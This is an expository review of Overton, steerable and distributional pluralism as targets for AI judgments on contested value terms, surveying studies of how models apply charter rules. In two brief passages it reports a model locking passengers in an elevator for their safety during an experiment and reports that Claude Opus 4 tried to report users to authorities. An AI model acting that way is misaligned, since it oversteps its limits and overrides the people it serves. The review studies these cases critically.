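# Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism as targets for contested judgments

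## What makes a judgment contested, and what are the three targets?

Overton pluralism, steerable pluralism and distributional pluralism are three standards for how an AI system should behave when people disagree about the right answer. An Overton-pluralistic system presents the whole range of reasonable views. A steerable system adopts whichever perspective someone specifies. A distributional system gives each answer as often as a chosen group of people gives it. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defined all three as targets for large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots and software agents. The proposal is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make such systems act in line with human intentions and values. It responds to the complaint that the field's usual methods fit a model to the average of many people's preferences and so treat disagreement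 as noise.

Disagreement is hard to avoid with value terms, words such as "harmful", "fair" or "deceptive" that both describe and evaluate an act. Developers put these words into charters, the written principles (often called constitutions or model specifications) that they train models to follow. Other institutions also ask models to apply disputed words. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes an Iowa school district that had to comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts". In 2023 the district used ChatGPT to screen the catalogue, so staff did not have to review each book.

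In a smaller example, a charter contains the rule "do not deceive". An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on someone's behalf, writes a condolence note and sends it in its client's name without saying that an AI wrote it. In a hypothetical survey of 100 people, 60 say this is not deceptive (view A), 30 say it is (view B), and 10 say it depends on whether the recipient would mind (view C).

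### Core and penumbra

The standard example of an open case comes from law, where Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and airplanes. Hart reasoned that people can communicate with a general word only if it has standard instances that nobody doubts, and he called these its core of settled meaning. A penumbra of debatable cases surrounds the core, sharing some features with the standard instances and lacking others. There will always be debatable cases because invention and nature keep producing variants of familiar things.

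Deduction from the rule cannot settle a penumbral case. Someone has to take responsibility for deciding whether the word applies, and Hart thought that such a decision could be rational without being logically conclusive. People extend a value term when they decide whether it applies to a case that its earlier uses did not settle.

The core may be less solid than Hart supposed. Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in the *Harvard Law Review*, asked about a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep the memorial out. According to Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller meant the example to show that a rule's language can never determine a legal outcome by itself. The same problem arises with value terms. A surprise party requires deceiving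 the guest of honor, but few people would want "do not deceive" to forbid it.

Earlier decisions can close some of the gap. In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald (2026) take up the philosopher John Horty's account of precedent, which relies on how past courts ranked the reasons before them instead of on the core. Suppose a court has held that a moped is a prohibited vehicle because the danger its motor and speed pose to pedestrians outweighs its recreational use. A later court must then also prohibit a motorized scooter that poses the same danger. It must allow a child's tricycle, because recreational use is the only reason that applies. An ambulance involves a reason that no earlier court weighed, so the court may rule either way, and its ruling adds to the ranking for later cases.

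The condolence note looks more like the ambulance than the scooter. People have long signed letters that a secretary drafted, which favors view A. But when an agent writes and sends the note alone, no person has composed the sympathy, which was not the case with the secretary's letters.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and essential contest

A case can fall in the penumbra for different reasons, and the reason affects what would help. An ambiguous term has several separate meanings. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of "harmful", which may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A vague term, such as "tall", has one meaning with an unclear boundary, since no particular height makes a person tall. Many terms are both ambiguous and vague. Even when people agree that "harmful" refers to emotional harm, they may be unable to say whether a given remark causes it.

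The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives a test based on what a speaker is free to do. "Child" can mean an offspring of any age or an immature one, and a speaker can clear up that ambiguity by announcing which she meant. But she cannot make the word literally mean "anyone under eighteen" by announcing it. She can propose that line for a special purpose, but that changes the usage, and others may judge the proposal by its simplicity or usefulness.

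Both defects appear in the condolence note example. Some of the 100 people may take "deceive" to require an intention to mislead, while others count any false belief that the sender could have prevented. If they disagree only about the word's meaning, asking which sense they mean will largely resolve the disagreement. But even if they all agree that to deceive is to knowingly leave someone with a false belief about something important, they could still disagree about whether the authorship of a condolence note is important enough.

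The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that vagueness also concerns which features of a case count and how to weigh them against each other, as with "good" said of a sport or "intelligent" said of behavior. "Deceptive" is vague in this way, because intention, the falsity of the belief, the stakes and the recipient's expectations all arguably matter.

Philosophers disagree about what a reasonable person should do with a borderline case. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says that vague meaning often leaves room for permissible disagreement, because individuals can set the criteria and thresholds differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is less permissive about absolute borderline cases, which no possible inquiry could settle. It says that both sides have gone beyond their evidence and ought to become agnostic. This matters for the three targets because,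 if the note is merely an absolute borderline case, a system that presents A and B as two respectable positions gives both too much credit.

The best reason to resist that conclusion is an argument by Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*. Gallie held that some disputes are genuine even though no argument can resolve them, and that respectable arguments and evidence sustain them. He called the concepts at their center essentially contested and gave five defining conditions:

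- The concept is appraisive: it credits someone with a valued achievement.
- The achievement is internally complex, though people attribute its worth to it as a whole.
- Rival descriptions can rank its parts in different orders of importance without absurdity.
- The achievement is open, meaning that changing circumstances can modify it in ways that nobody can prescribe or predict.
- Each party recognizes that others contest its use, and has at least some appreciation of their criteria.

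Gallie's illustration is a championship in a game something like skittles, with no points and no official judges. One team relies entirely on speed, another on direction, and others on swerve or spin, and each team's supporters sincerely maintain that it plays the game best. Gallie connected these conditions to the two defects above. Such a concept is liable to be ambiguous from the start, since people who apply it have different descriptions of the achievement in mind. It is also persistently vague, since one proper use is no sure guide to the next.

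Gallie added two conditions to distinguish an essentially contested concept from a confused one, where the teams are just playing different games under one name. All users must acknowledge the authority of an original exemplar, such as an admired earlier team, from which the concept derives. It must also be plausible that their competition sustains or develops what the exemplar achieved.

Some value terms fit Gallie's account better than others. His examples were art, democracy, social justice and adherence to a religion. He set the central concepts of ethics apart because their everyday use seems to have a single description that everybody acknowledges. "Fair" plausibly qualifies through social justice, which he thought people describe in two opposed ways, by merit and by cooperation. "Deceptive" and "harmful" fit less well, if only because they name faults rather than achievements. Disputes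 over "do not deceive" may therefore not all be essential in Gallie's sense.

A weaker notion is enough for the three targets. A judgment about whether a value term applies to a case is contested when informed and reasonable people disagree about it. In political philosophy, John Rawls argued that certain "burdens of judgment" explain why reasonable people continue to disagree. *Burdens of judgment* (2015) summarizes his idea that accepting these burdens helps people resist treating their own doctrine as sufficient grounds for coercing those who reject it.

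### Doubt, disagreement and error

A 60/30/10 split could arise among people who are sure of their answers or among people who are close to guessing. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked thirty college students in two separate sessions whether each of 540 items belonged to a category. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, and they gave the same answers both times. On borderline items such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and frequently changed their own answers between sessions. The same happened when they were asked whether an elevator is a vehicle, so Hart's penumbra appears even when nobody is applying a rule. But the students matched their own earlier answers considerably better than they matched one another, so wavering cannot explain all of the disagreement.

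Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, turn this difference into arithmetic. They ask each person whether a rule permits a case and, separately, whether it prohibits the case. Someone who answers "permits" and "does not prohibit" scores 1, someone who gives the opposite pair scores 0, and someone who says that the rule does neither scores 0.5. With x̄ as the average score, the disagreement on the case is

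d = 4 x̄ (1 − x̄)

The result ranges from 0, for full consensus, to 1. It is twice the chance that two verdicts drawn independently from the group would conflict. It is also the exact sum of two parts, one from indecision within individuals and one from differences between them.

If view A is scored as 1, view B as 0 and view C as 0.5, the condolence note has an average of 0.65 and a disagreement of 0.91, of which 0.81 lies between people and 0.10 within them. If all 100 people had held view C, the disagreement would be 1, all of it within individuals. It would also be 1 if 50 people were certain of A and 50 were certain of B, but all of it would then lie between people, so the total alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

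One limit of the scoring is that it counts the ten people who hold View C as undecided, even though they may have no doubts. They hold a definite conditional view and lack one fact about the recipient.

Doubt and disagreement also respond to different treatment. Dong and colleagues describe a workflow by Chen and Zhang (2023) that supplied more context when individuals were unsure and used deliberation when people with different perspectives disagreed. This reduced both problems, while treating every case the same way tended to reduce one and worsen the other. Finding out whether the recipient would mind would settle the question for someone who holds view C, but it might not change the mind of anyone who holds A or B.

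Disagreement can also come from plain error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) uses "error" only for labels that people assign for invalid reasons, such as carelessness, a misread instruction or a faulty interface. It reports that more than 30% of the examples in two public sets of human judgments about model answers contain disagreement, and that pure error explains fewer than 25% of those disagreements. In a case study, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) traced disagreement largely to stable tendencies of individual labelers. Certain pairs of labelers consistently agreed and others consistently disagreed, which random errors would not produce.

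These findings make it hard to dismiss disagreement as noise, but they do not establish that each side is reasonable, since a person can be consistently misinformed. Separating reasonable views from mistaken ones requires a further judgment, and the definition of Overton pluralism includes that judgment.

### The three definitions

Sorensen and colleagues write x for a question, y for an answer and M for the model. They call an answer correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable on weaker grounds: the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or significant swaths of the population would agree with it. Developers may impose further restrictions, for safety among other things. If R contains every pairing of a question with a reasonable answer, the window for a question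 is

W(x) = { y : (x, y) ∈ R }

The Overton window for a question x is the set of all reasonable answers to x. The term is generalized from political science, where it means the range of policy ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.

**Overton pluralism** requires M(x) = W(x), meaning that the system's output contains every answer in the window and none from outside it. A single text can meet this requirement if it includes all of those answers. Because the definition of a reasonable answer uses "or", the window includes views with decent evidence but few adherents, as well as popular views with little evidence. The definition doesn't specify what share of the population counts as "significant swaths". In the condolence note example, view C is in the window if the cutoff is 5%, but if the cutoff is 15%, it would have to qualify on its evidence.

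**Steerable pluralism** adds a second input, an attribute that someone may ask the model to reflect, such as a culture, a school of philosophy or a particular value. Given a question x and an attribute a from the set A of allowed attributes, the model's answer M(x, a) must faithfully reflect a. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as faithful if it is consistent with the attribute or follows from it. These are very different requirements, because an ethical code that doesn't address ghostwritten letters is consistent with opposing views on them but implies neither. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that an ethical framework may yield one faithful answer to a hard moral question, while members of a population may disagree with each other. Someone also has to decide which attributes to allow, and hateful ones are obvious candidates for exclusion.

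**Distributional pluralism** concerns frequencies. For a population G, the model must be as likely to give the answer y as the members of G are. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the condition as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

The left side is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x for the reference group g, and the right side is the corresponding probability among the humans. Researchers have to estimate the human side from samples, so the model's target is uncertain. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a proportional model will often give a common answer even if it is harmful, unless the developer first removes unreasonable answers with something like an Overton window. They also warn that randomness is undesirable where a model's behavior needs tight control.

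The condolence note shows how much the targets differ. Suppose someone asks whether the agent broke the rule "do not deceive", and all three views fall within the Overton window.

| Target | What the system says |
|---|---|
| Overton | "Many people see no deception, because signing words that someone else drafted is an old custom. Others do, because the recipient will take the words for the client's own. Some say it depends on whether this recipient would mind." |
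| Steerable, with view B specified | "Yes, this was deceptive. The recipient will believe that the client wrote the note." |
| Distributional, with the 100 people as the population | "Not deceptive" about 60 times in 100, "deceptive" about 30 times, "it depends on whether the recipient would mind" about 10 times |

A single answer from the distributional system looks like an ordinary verdict, because the pattern appears only when the question is asked many times. The Overton answer shows the disagreement in one response, but it doesn't settle whether an agent should send the note. Under the steerable target, the answer depends on the instruction, and a client who specified view A would get the opposite answer.

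A model that meets one target may still miss another. Wu and Bodhwani note that a model can produce many different answers and still miss positions that real people hold, and that it may respond to a demographic label with stereotypes. Variety is also not always desirable, because a distributional system should nearly always give the same answer when nearly everyone in the population agrees.

### Whose judgments count

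All the answers about the note come from the same 100 people, but we have not yet specified who they are. Wu and Bodhwani separate this question from the choice of target. The target is what the system should do with disagreement, and the reference population is the people whose judgments define success. They sort reference populations into three classes: a whole undivided population, a country or region, and a subgroup that shares some social or demographic attribute. They exclude the preferences of a single user, because predicting what one person wants does not show that a system represents disagreement among many.

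The result of an evaluation can reverse depending on whether a model is compared with the whole population or with each group in it. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size, whose members choose an option with probability 0.8 in one group and 0.2 in the other. A model swaps the two probabilities. Humans and the model both choose the option half the time overall, so the model matches the combined population perfectly but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

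Something similar could be true of the 60/30/10 split. People who send condolence notes through an assistant might favor view A, and people who have recently received such notes might favor view B. Dividing the population into smaller groups would reveal that, but each group would have fewer respondents, so its estimate would be less reliable.

Overton pluralism also needs a reference population, because whether "significant swaths" of people hold a view depends on which people are counted, but researchers have given this less attention. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works available by mid-October 2026 and found 29 that stated both a target and an empirically grounded reference population. Those 29 contained 38 combinations of target and population: 18 for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable pluralism and 4 for Overton pluralism. All four Overton combinations used an undivided population,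 and the review found no eligible work on which views count as reasonable within a particular country or subgroup.

A rule such as "do not deceive" does not specify a reference population. The 100 people might be the client's compatriots, the bereaved, or users of the agent around the world, and each group could produce a different window and different shares. Sorensen and colleagues raise the same problem for a general-purpose system like ChatGPT and leave open whose answers it should match.

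## What do models do with contested terms when no target is set?

A developer who trains a model to follow "do not deceive" without instructions about disagreement has set none of the three targets. The model still has to treat the condolence note as either breaking the rule or not, and it will usually pick one reading without mentioning that there are others.

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4 that it controlled an elevator and had to obey Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm through inaction. After one passenger mentioned a lockdown over a deadly virus, a couple insisted on going to the lobby, and the model locked them in the elevator to keep them safe. When the researchers told it that some time had passed, it released the couple,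 reasoning that further confinement might do more harm than good. The wording of the law had not changed, but the model first gave priority to the harm of infection and later gave more weight to the harm of captivity.

Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, measured how often models acknowledge this kind of difficulty. They wrote 91 prompts in which objectives conflict, people with a legitimate stake disagree, or important information is missing. Four models recognized the problem and handled it suitably in only 13.7% of 364 responses, or 27.2% counting partial successes. In one failure, the right answer to a factual question depended on a definition, but the model gave a plausible date without settling which definition applied. This was a small pilot with deliberately hard prompts, so the percentages don't show how often models succeed in everyday use.

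### Five judges and 56 rules

He and colleagues also tested how far models differ when they apply the same principle. They used the constitution that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in 2023. In Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, a model judges which of two draft answers better follows a randomly chosen principle. Those judgments become training data, so the judging model's reading of a principle shapes how the trained model behaves.

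The researchers turned 56 of Anthropic's principles into freestanding rules, such as "Your response must support and encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood." Five openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged whether a chatbot's response complied with a rule, answering yes or no. The conversations came from WildChat, a collection of a million real exchanges with ChatGPT. The researchers tested all 56 rules on 1,000 conversations and the five most divisive on 5,000.

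They measured disagreement by entropy, which is higher the more evenly the verdicts are spread. If P(y) is the share of judges who give verdict y, the entropy is

D = − Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

Suppose five judges assess the condolence note under the rule "do not deceive". If they all give the same verdict, the entropy is 0. If four find no breach and one finds a breach, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72. A three-to-two split gives 0.97, close to the maximum of 1 for an even split. One dissenting judge therefore produces most of the possible entropy. Entropy also doesn't depend on which verdict has the majority, so a panel scores 0 whether it unanimously condemns the note or clears it.

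For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, the figure was over 85%. One requires that a response "clearly recognize a right to universal equality" and fair treatment, and the other that it "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

These figures probably overstate how much the models disagree about values. If a user asks for a spreadsheet formula and the chatbot supplies one, it is unclear whether the response "clearly recognizes" a right to equality. One judge might require an explicit statement, while another might pass any response that doesn't deny the right. The judges could not answer that the rule was irrelevant.

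Another result from the study supports this explanation. The researchers had a single Qwen model apply each rule under 12 different interpretive strategies, and the equality rule was the most stable. Its entropy never rose above 0.029, even though it was one of the two rules that most often divided the five judges. Something other than interpretive strategy must divide the models on this rule, and different assumptions about silence are a likely explanation.

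### Broad readings and clearer rules

The 12 strategies come from methods courts use to interpret statutes. The "narrow" strategy resembles textualism, which keeps closely to a law's words, and the "broad" strategy resembles purposivism, which looks to the law's purpose. To find each model's default, He and colleagues selected conversations where these two strategies led to opposite verdicts, then checked which one matched the model's verdict when it was given no strategy.

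All five models leaned toward broad readings on average, but this varied by rule. Broad readings dominated entirely for a rule about minimizing existential risks to humanity, while most models read a rule about being ethical and avoiding toxicity, racism and sexism more narrowly.

A model that reads a contested term broadly can do things nobody asked for. He et al. cite reports that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users to the authorities for conduct it classed as "egregiously immoral". They suggest that a principle favoring responses that are "less risky for humanity in the long run" could encourage such paternalism, though they acknowledge that a causal link is hard to establish.

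Giving all five judges the same strategy generally reduced their disagreement. On the five most divisive rules, entropy was at or near its highest when the judges had no strategy. Many strategies helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about benefiting humanity.

Rewriting the rules had a larger effect. The researchers had one model propose new wordings and another judge them under each of the 12 strategies. Entropy fell close to zero for all five rewritten rules. One rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, and changing this to "not promote or condone" reduced its average entropy from 0.265 to 0.027.

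This new wording makes the spreadsheet case easy, because a formula doesn't promote torture, though it doesn't oppose it either. Most of the seven people who checked the selected rewrites found no substantial change in meaning. But the new rule no longer requires active opposition, so at least some of the added agreement probably came from the weaker requirement.

### Do other models read the same words the same way?

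*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) studied principles that models had inferred from people's choices between pairs of chatbot responses. Six models applied the same principles to such pairs. When two models both judged that a principle applied, they favored the same response about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models could answer that a principle did not apply, so irrelevant principles are much less likely to explain their disagreement.

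Much of the disagreement came from inconsistency within each model. When Clifford and colleagues ran the same model twice on the same principles, its verdicts differed about 19% of the time. Switching to a different model raised that to about 27%. The students who sorted borderline objects into categories similarly changed their own answers and disagreed with one another.

A list of principles also leaves open how to combine them. Suppose a charter contains both "do not deceive" and "do not distress the bereaved". Adding "written by an AI" to the condolence note might satisfy the first and violate the second. Clifford and colleagues compared two ways of resolving such conflicts: having a model read the whole list and choose a response, and taking a majority vote of the verdicts on each separate principle. The two methods agreed 73.4% of the time, which is close to the figure for different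 models but measures agreement between methods.

Filtering out weak principles and rewriting vague ones raised the agreement between the two methods to 78.4%, but agreement between different models barely changed, from 72.2% to 73.0%. He et al. got much better results from rewriting, but they used a single model to apply all 12 strategies, and a wording that is clear to one model may not be clear to another. The comparison is inexact because Clifford et al. rewrote principles mainly to predict people's choices better. They conclude that a constitution should be evaluated together with the model that applies it.

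### How do model readings compare with people's?

Legal interpretation is a useful test because American judges often ask how an ordinary reader would understand a statute or contract. Some have started consulting models, a practice that *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) calls "generative interpretation". In one insurance case, Judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to help decide whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that the model gave an unqualified yes to some prompts and the opposite answer to others.

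In *Prompting from the bench* (2025), Purushothama, Min and colleagues argue that training on large amounts of text doesn't prepare models to analyze ordinary meaning. Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Speaking of Language*, summarize that study and later work from Schneider's laboratory. Leading commercial models are less sensitive to the wording of a question than smaller ones, and their answers correlate somewhat with people's judgments. But they still sometimes give implausible answers when they must answer yes or no. Schneider and Anastasopoulos think models are probably most useful to a judge for generating arguments on both sides.

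The word "reasonable" is closer to the value terms in a charter. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models 25 questions about legally reasonable quantities, 20 times each. The questions included how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home and how much a city should charge for a permit to demonstrate in a park. They also surveyed 500 people. About half gave reasonable amounts, and the others gave ideal ones.

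The models' answers often fell within the range of human answers but varied less. Some models applied a flexible standard almost as a fixed rule. The models' answers also tended to favor the government and corporations more than people's answers did, and they were closer to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents. Patel and colleagues describe these patterns as preliminary.

*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) reports that models reproduced the direction of people's judgments about negligence, consent and contracts, but often exaggerated or understated the size of the effects. In the negligence study, models were even more sensitive to social norms than people were. Such errors could change the verdict in a borderline case. A model might correctly treat the custom of signing letters drafted by others as a reason to think the condolence note isn't deceptive, but give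 it too much weight.

Models can disagree with each other and still cover a narrower range of views than people do, which may explain why some studies find frequent disagreement among models and others find uniformity. For example, five judges might split three to two between views A and B on the condolence note, while none gives view C, that it depends on the recipient. The studies also used different models and tasks. The judges in He and colleagues' study date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026.

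### Is divergence a problem or a warning?

He and colleagues treat divergence mainly as a problem to reduce. Their formal objective is to find wording that minimizes disagreement among reasonable interpreters, even in the most divisive scenario. They point out that legal systems use precedent and appeals to limit arbitrary interpretations, while AI training has nothing comparable. Without them, an ambiguous rule can produce behavior that neither its writers nor its users expected.

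Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry more about models choosing a single reading. They use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a word has several legitimate interpretations but a model settles on one, bypassing the ways people normally debate and justify meanings. People and institutions also have to settle ambiguous words, but models do so cheaply and at enormous scale, users often treat their output as final, and there is usually no identifiable decision-maker to appeal to.

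Their paper describes nine kinds of risk, several of which apply directly to charters:

- **Displacement of interpretive authority:** the power to settle a word's meaning moves from publicly accountable people to the companies that design and deploy models.
- **Normative smuggling:** a model substitutes its own value judgment for the user's and presents it as a neutral application of the word.
- **Epistemic narrowing:** other reasonable readings disappear from view, as does the fact that a case was borderline.
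- **Monoculture:** many models settle a word in the same way, so rival readings gradually disappear.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues see the 85% disagreement over "humanity's benefit" as a sign that the rule delegates a moral choice to the model. They argue that agreement could be worse, because if all five judges had agreed, the model would still be making that choice but it would be harder to notice. In a study they use as an example, models asked for "unbiased" answers consistently ignored differences between groups. A consistency test would not have flagged this, even though some plausible conceptions of fairness require taking those differences into account.

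The two positions are closer than they sound. He et al. say that ambiguity can reflect legitimate trade-offs and that a consistent reading may still differ from what the rule's author intended. Gur-Arieh et al. accept that models often have to pick one interpretation to be useful.

The evidence supports Gur-Arieh and colleagues' warning about agreement. Patel and colleagues found that models can be more uniform than people and still lean in a particular direction. But disagreement between models is weak evidence that several moral positions are reasonable, because some of it may come from irrelevant rules and much of it appears when the same model runs twice. If a model clears the condolence note on one run and condemns it on the next, the two verdicts show that the rule, as that model applies it, hasn't settled the case, but they don't represent views A and B.

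### When is consistency worth having?

Consistency is most valuable when people need to plan around a decision. Dong and colleagues note that American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to follow. A client who uses an agent to send condolence notes likewise needs to know whether the agent will disclose that an AI wrote them. A client who considers silence deceptive can add a disclosure, but only if the agent's behavior is predictable. Consistency also prevents two clients with identical notes from being treated differently by chance. These benefits don't require everyone to accept the chosen reading.

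The drawback is that if every agent follows view A, the 30 people in the survey who hold view B lose every time. Random variation would sometimes give them the result they prefer, but it wouldn't give them a say in the rule. A published reading, with a named person or body responsible for it and a way to challenge it, would serve them better.

Consistency also doesn't require a complete definition. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that some judges decide only the dispute in front of them and avoid broad statements, so that later courts can develop the law. Similarly, a developer could require agents to disclose that they wrote a condolence note, but leave open what counts as deception in a birthday card or a business email.

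Inconsistency can help developers find the cases that need such a decision. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation system in which a model applies several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts conflict, the case goes to human policymakers, who can clarify the text. Clifford and colleagues also suggest flagging unstable examples for people to review. But this approach misses cases where a model consistently applies one disputed reading, as with the "unbiased" answers. To find those, developers would also need to compare the model's verdicts with those of a varied group of people.

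One argument for leaving terms open is that vague language helps people with different goals work together. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite the slogan "we are the 99%" as an example. Dong and colleagues tested a version of this idea on proposals from four online consultations, using simulated raters to measure ambiguity. More ambiguous proposals did not attract more support across opposing groups. In data from a separate British experiment, participants were less likely to agree strongly with more ambiguous statements. These are only correlations, but they give developers little reason to expect vague wording to win a charter broader support.

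Consistency matters much less when the person asking can apply their own standards. Two parents who ask whether a film is "appropriate" for their children do not particularly need the same answer. One may care about violence and the other about sexual content, and a single verdict could hide the information each of them needs.

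## What does presenting the range of reasonable views require?

An Overton-pluralistic answer would serve both parents who asked whether a film is "appropriate", because it would describe the violence as well as the sexual content. To build or test a system that gives such answers, developers have to collect people's views, group statements that express the same view, and decide which views are reasonable enough to belong in the Overton window. The system then writes an answer, and someone checks how much of the window it covers.

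Even the grouping involves a choice, because views can be grouped by verdict or by reason. Suppose two people hold view A, that the condolence note isn't deceptive. One says that people have always signed letters drafted by secretaries, and the other says that the sympathy is real no matter who typed it. Someone could accept one reason and reject the other. The 60/30/10 split groups people by verdict. Grouping them by reason might give eight or ten views instead of three.

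Deciding which views are reasonable involves another judgment. A view can qualify because of the evidence for it or because enough people hold it. Researchers have mostly relied on popular support, because they can count it. A threshold of 15% support would exclude view C, although it may be the most careful of the three.

### Coverage and validity

Wu and Bodhwani give two formulas for checking an answer. If W is the set of views in the window and M is the set of views in the answer, then

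Coverage = |M ∩ W| / |W|

Validity = |M ∩ W| / |M|

Coverage is the fraction of views in the Overton window that the answer includes, and validity is the fraction of the answer's views that are in the window. Researchers can also weight coverage by how many people hold each view. The table shows the scores of four possible answers about the condolence note when all three views are in the window.

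| Views in the answer | Coverage | Validity | Coverage weighted by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1/3 | 1 | 60% |
| A and B | 2/3 | 1 | 90% |
| A, B and C | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| A, B, C and three views that nobody holds | 1 | 1/2 | 100% |

An answer that gives only view A covers one of the three views but most of the people. Which measure matters more depends on whether the goal is to show readers what they might think or to make sure few people feel ignored.

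The last row shows why coverage alone isn't enough. Adding a view to an answer can raise its coverage but never lower it, so a system scored only on coverage does best by listing every view anyone could hold. It could add that machines are incapable of deception, that all use of AI is deceptive, and that every condolence note is deceptive because nobody means it. Validity penalizes this padding, but it doesn't penalize stating view A in three different ways unless the checker first merges the duplicates.

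Validity also depends on the threshold for including a view in the window. With a 15% threshold, the answer that gives A, B and C still has full coverage, but its validity falls to 2/3 because one of those views is now outside the window, even though ten people hold it.

### Asking people whether an answer represents them

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents OvertonBench, the largest human test of coverage so far. It is based on a survey of 1,208 people in the United States, whose sample matched the country's population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. The survey used 60 questions, of which 15 were about political issues such as tariffs and the death penalty and 45 were about everyday values. Only a few of the questions, including "Is piracy theft?", ask whether a value term applies to a case.

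Each participant answered three questions. For each question, they wrote a short statement of their own view, then read responses from eight AI models released in 2024 and 2025 and rated how well each response represented their perspective, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully"). Finally, they voted agree, disagree or neutral on at least ten statements by other participants.

The researchers grouped participants by these votes, using a method from Polis, an online tool for public deliberation. The method puts people who vote alike into the same group without fixing the number of groups in advance. Grouping by votes avoids having a model decide whether two differently worded statements mean the same thing. The groups seem to reflect real differences, since participants agreed with 85% of the statements they voted on from their own group, but only 49% of those from other groups.

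A response covered a group's view if the group rated the response at least 4 on average. The paper's formal definition is slightly different and requires a majority of the people who hold a view to feel represented. If six of the ten people who hold view C rated a response 5 and the other four rated it 2, most of them would feel represented, but the average would be 3.8 and the view would not count as covered.

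After adjustment for differences between questions, the models covered an average of 39% of the views, or 48% when each view was weighted by the number of people who held it. On the unweighted measure, DeepSeek V3 scored highest, at 42%, and Gemma 3-27B lowest, at 35%. Most of the differences between models were too small to be statistically reliable.

Combining the models raises coverage to 0.69 if a view counts as covered when any of the eight responses represented it. Nearly a third of the views in the window were still missing from all eight.

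Poole-Dayan and colleagues also calculated that a system satisfying only the largest group on every question would have a weighted coverage of 0.524, higher than every model's except DeepSeek V3's (0.530). So the models often failed to satisfy even the largest group. The researchers suggest that ratings vary more within large groups, which makes it harder for the average rating to reach 4.

The gun control question shows how the scores work. Participants fell into six groups. One, with about 61% of participants, wanted stricter laws to reduce violence. Another, with about 5%, accepted the need for regulation but also affirmed the constitutional right to bear arms. A response that represents only these two groups has a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33, and a weighted coverage of 0.66. OpenAI's o4-mini got these scores, and the other seven models scored zero.

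A response can mention people's views and still score zero. People may give a low rating to a response that describes their position accurately but gives the opposing one equal space. If supporters and opponents of gun control both rate such a response 3, it gets no credit for either view. The scores therefore measure whether people feel represented, which is a stricter standard than whether the response mentions what they think.

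The level of the scores also depends on the cutoff. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried cutoffs between 3.6 and 4, and the top three models stayed the same. That supports the ranking, but it doesn't show that 0.39 is the right estimate of how much of the window a typical answer contains.

### Do newer models do better?

As of June 2026, the OvertonBench site still listed only the original eight models, although the researchers had also tested three newer ones with an automated judge. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, used a participant's written view and ratings of other responses to the same question to predict how that participant would rate one more.

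On the 15 political questions, predicted coverage was 0.36 for the older o4-mini, 0.35 for Grok-4, 0.33 for GPT-5.1 and 0.19 for Gemini 3 Pro. So newer models were not consistently better at covering the range of views, even though they were more capable in other ways.

These predictions are less certain than human ratings. The judge was off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.70 for averaging a participant's other ratings. It was better at ranking models, with a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results, but it overestimated the coverage of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.10, more than the gap between the best and worst models in the full survey.

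### What happens when the user has taken a side?

The OvertonBench questions didn't indicate what the user thought, but people often reveal their opinion when they ask a question. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* that models cover fewer views when users do this.

The researchers collected about 1,200 discussions from Reddit forums about economics, politics and personal conduct in a dataset called WildSCOPE. The conduct forum, where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong, is close to the condolence note example. The researchers' evaluation method, PLURALEVAL, splits the comments into single opinions, groups similar ones, and summarizes each group. A model then checks which summaries an answer supports.

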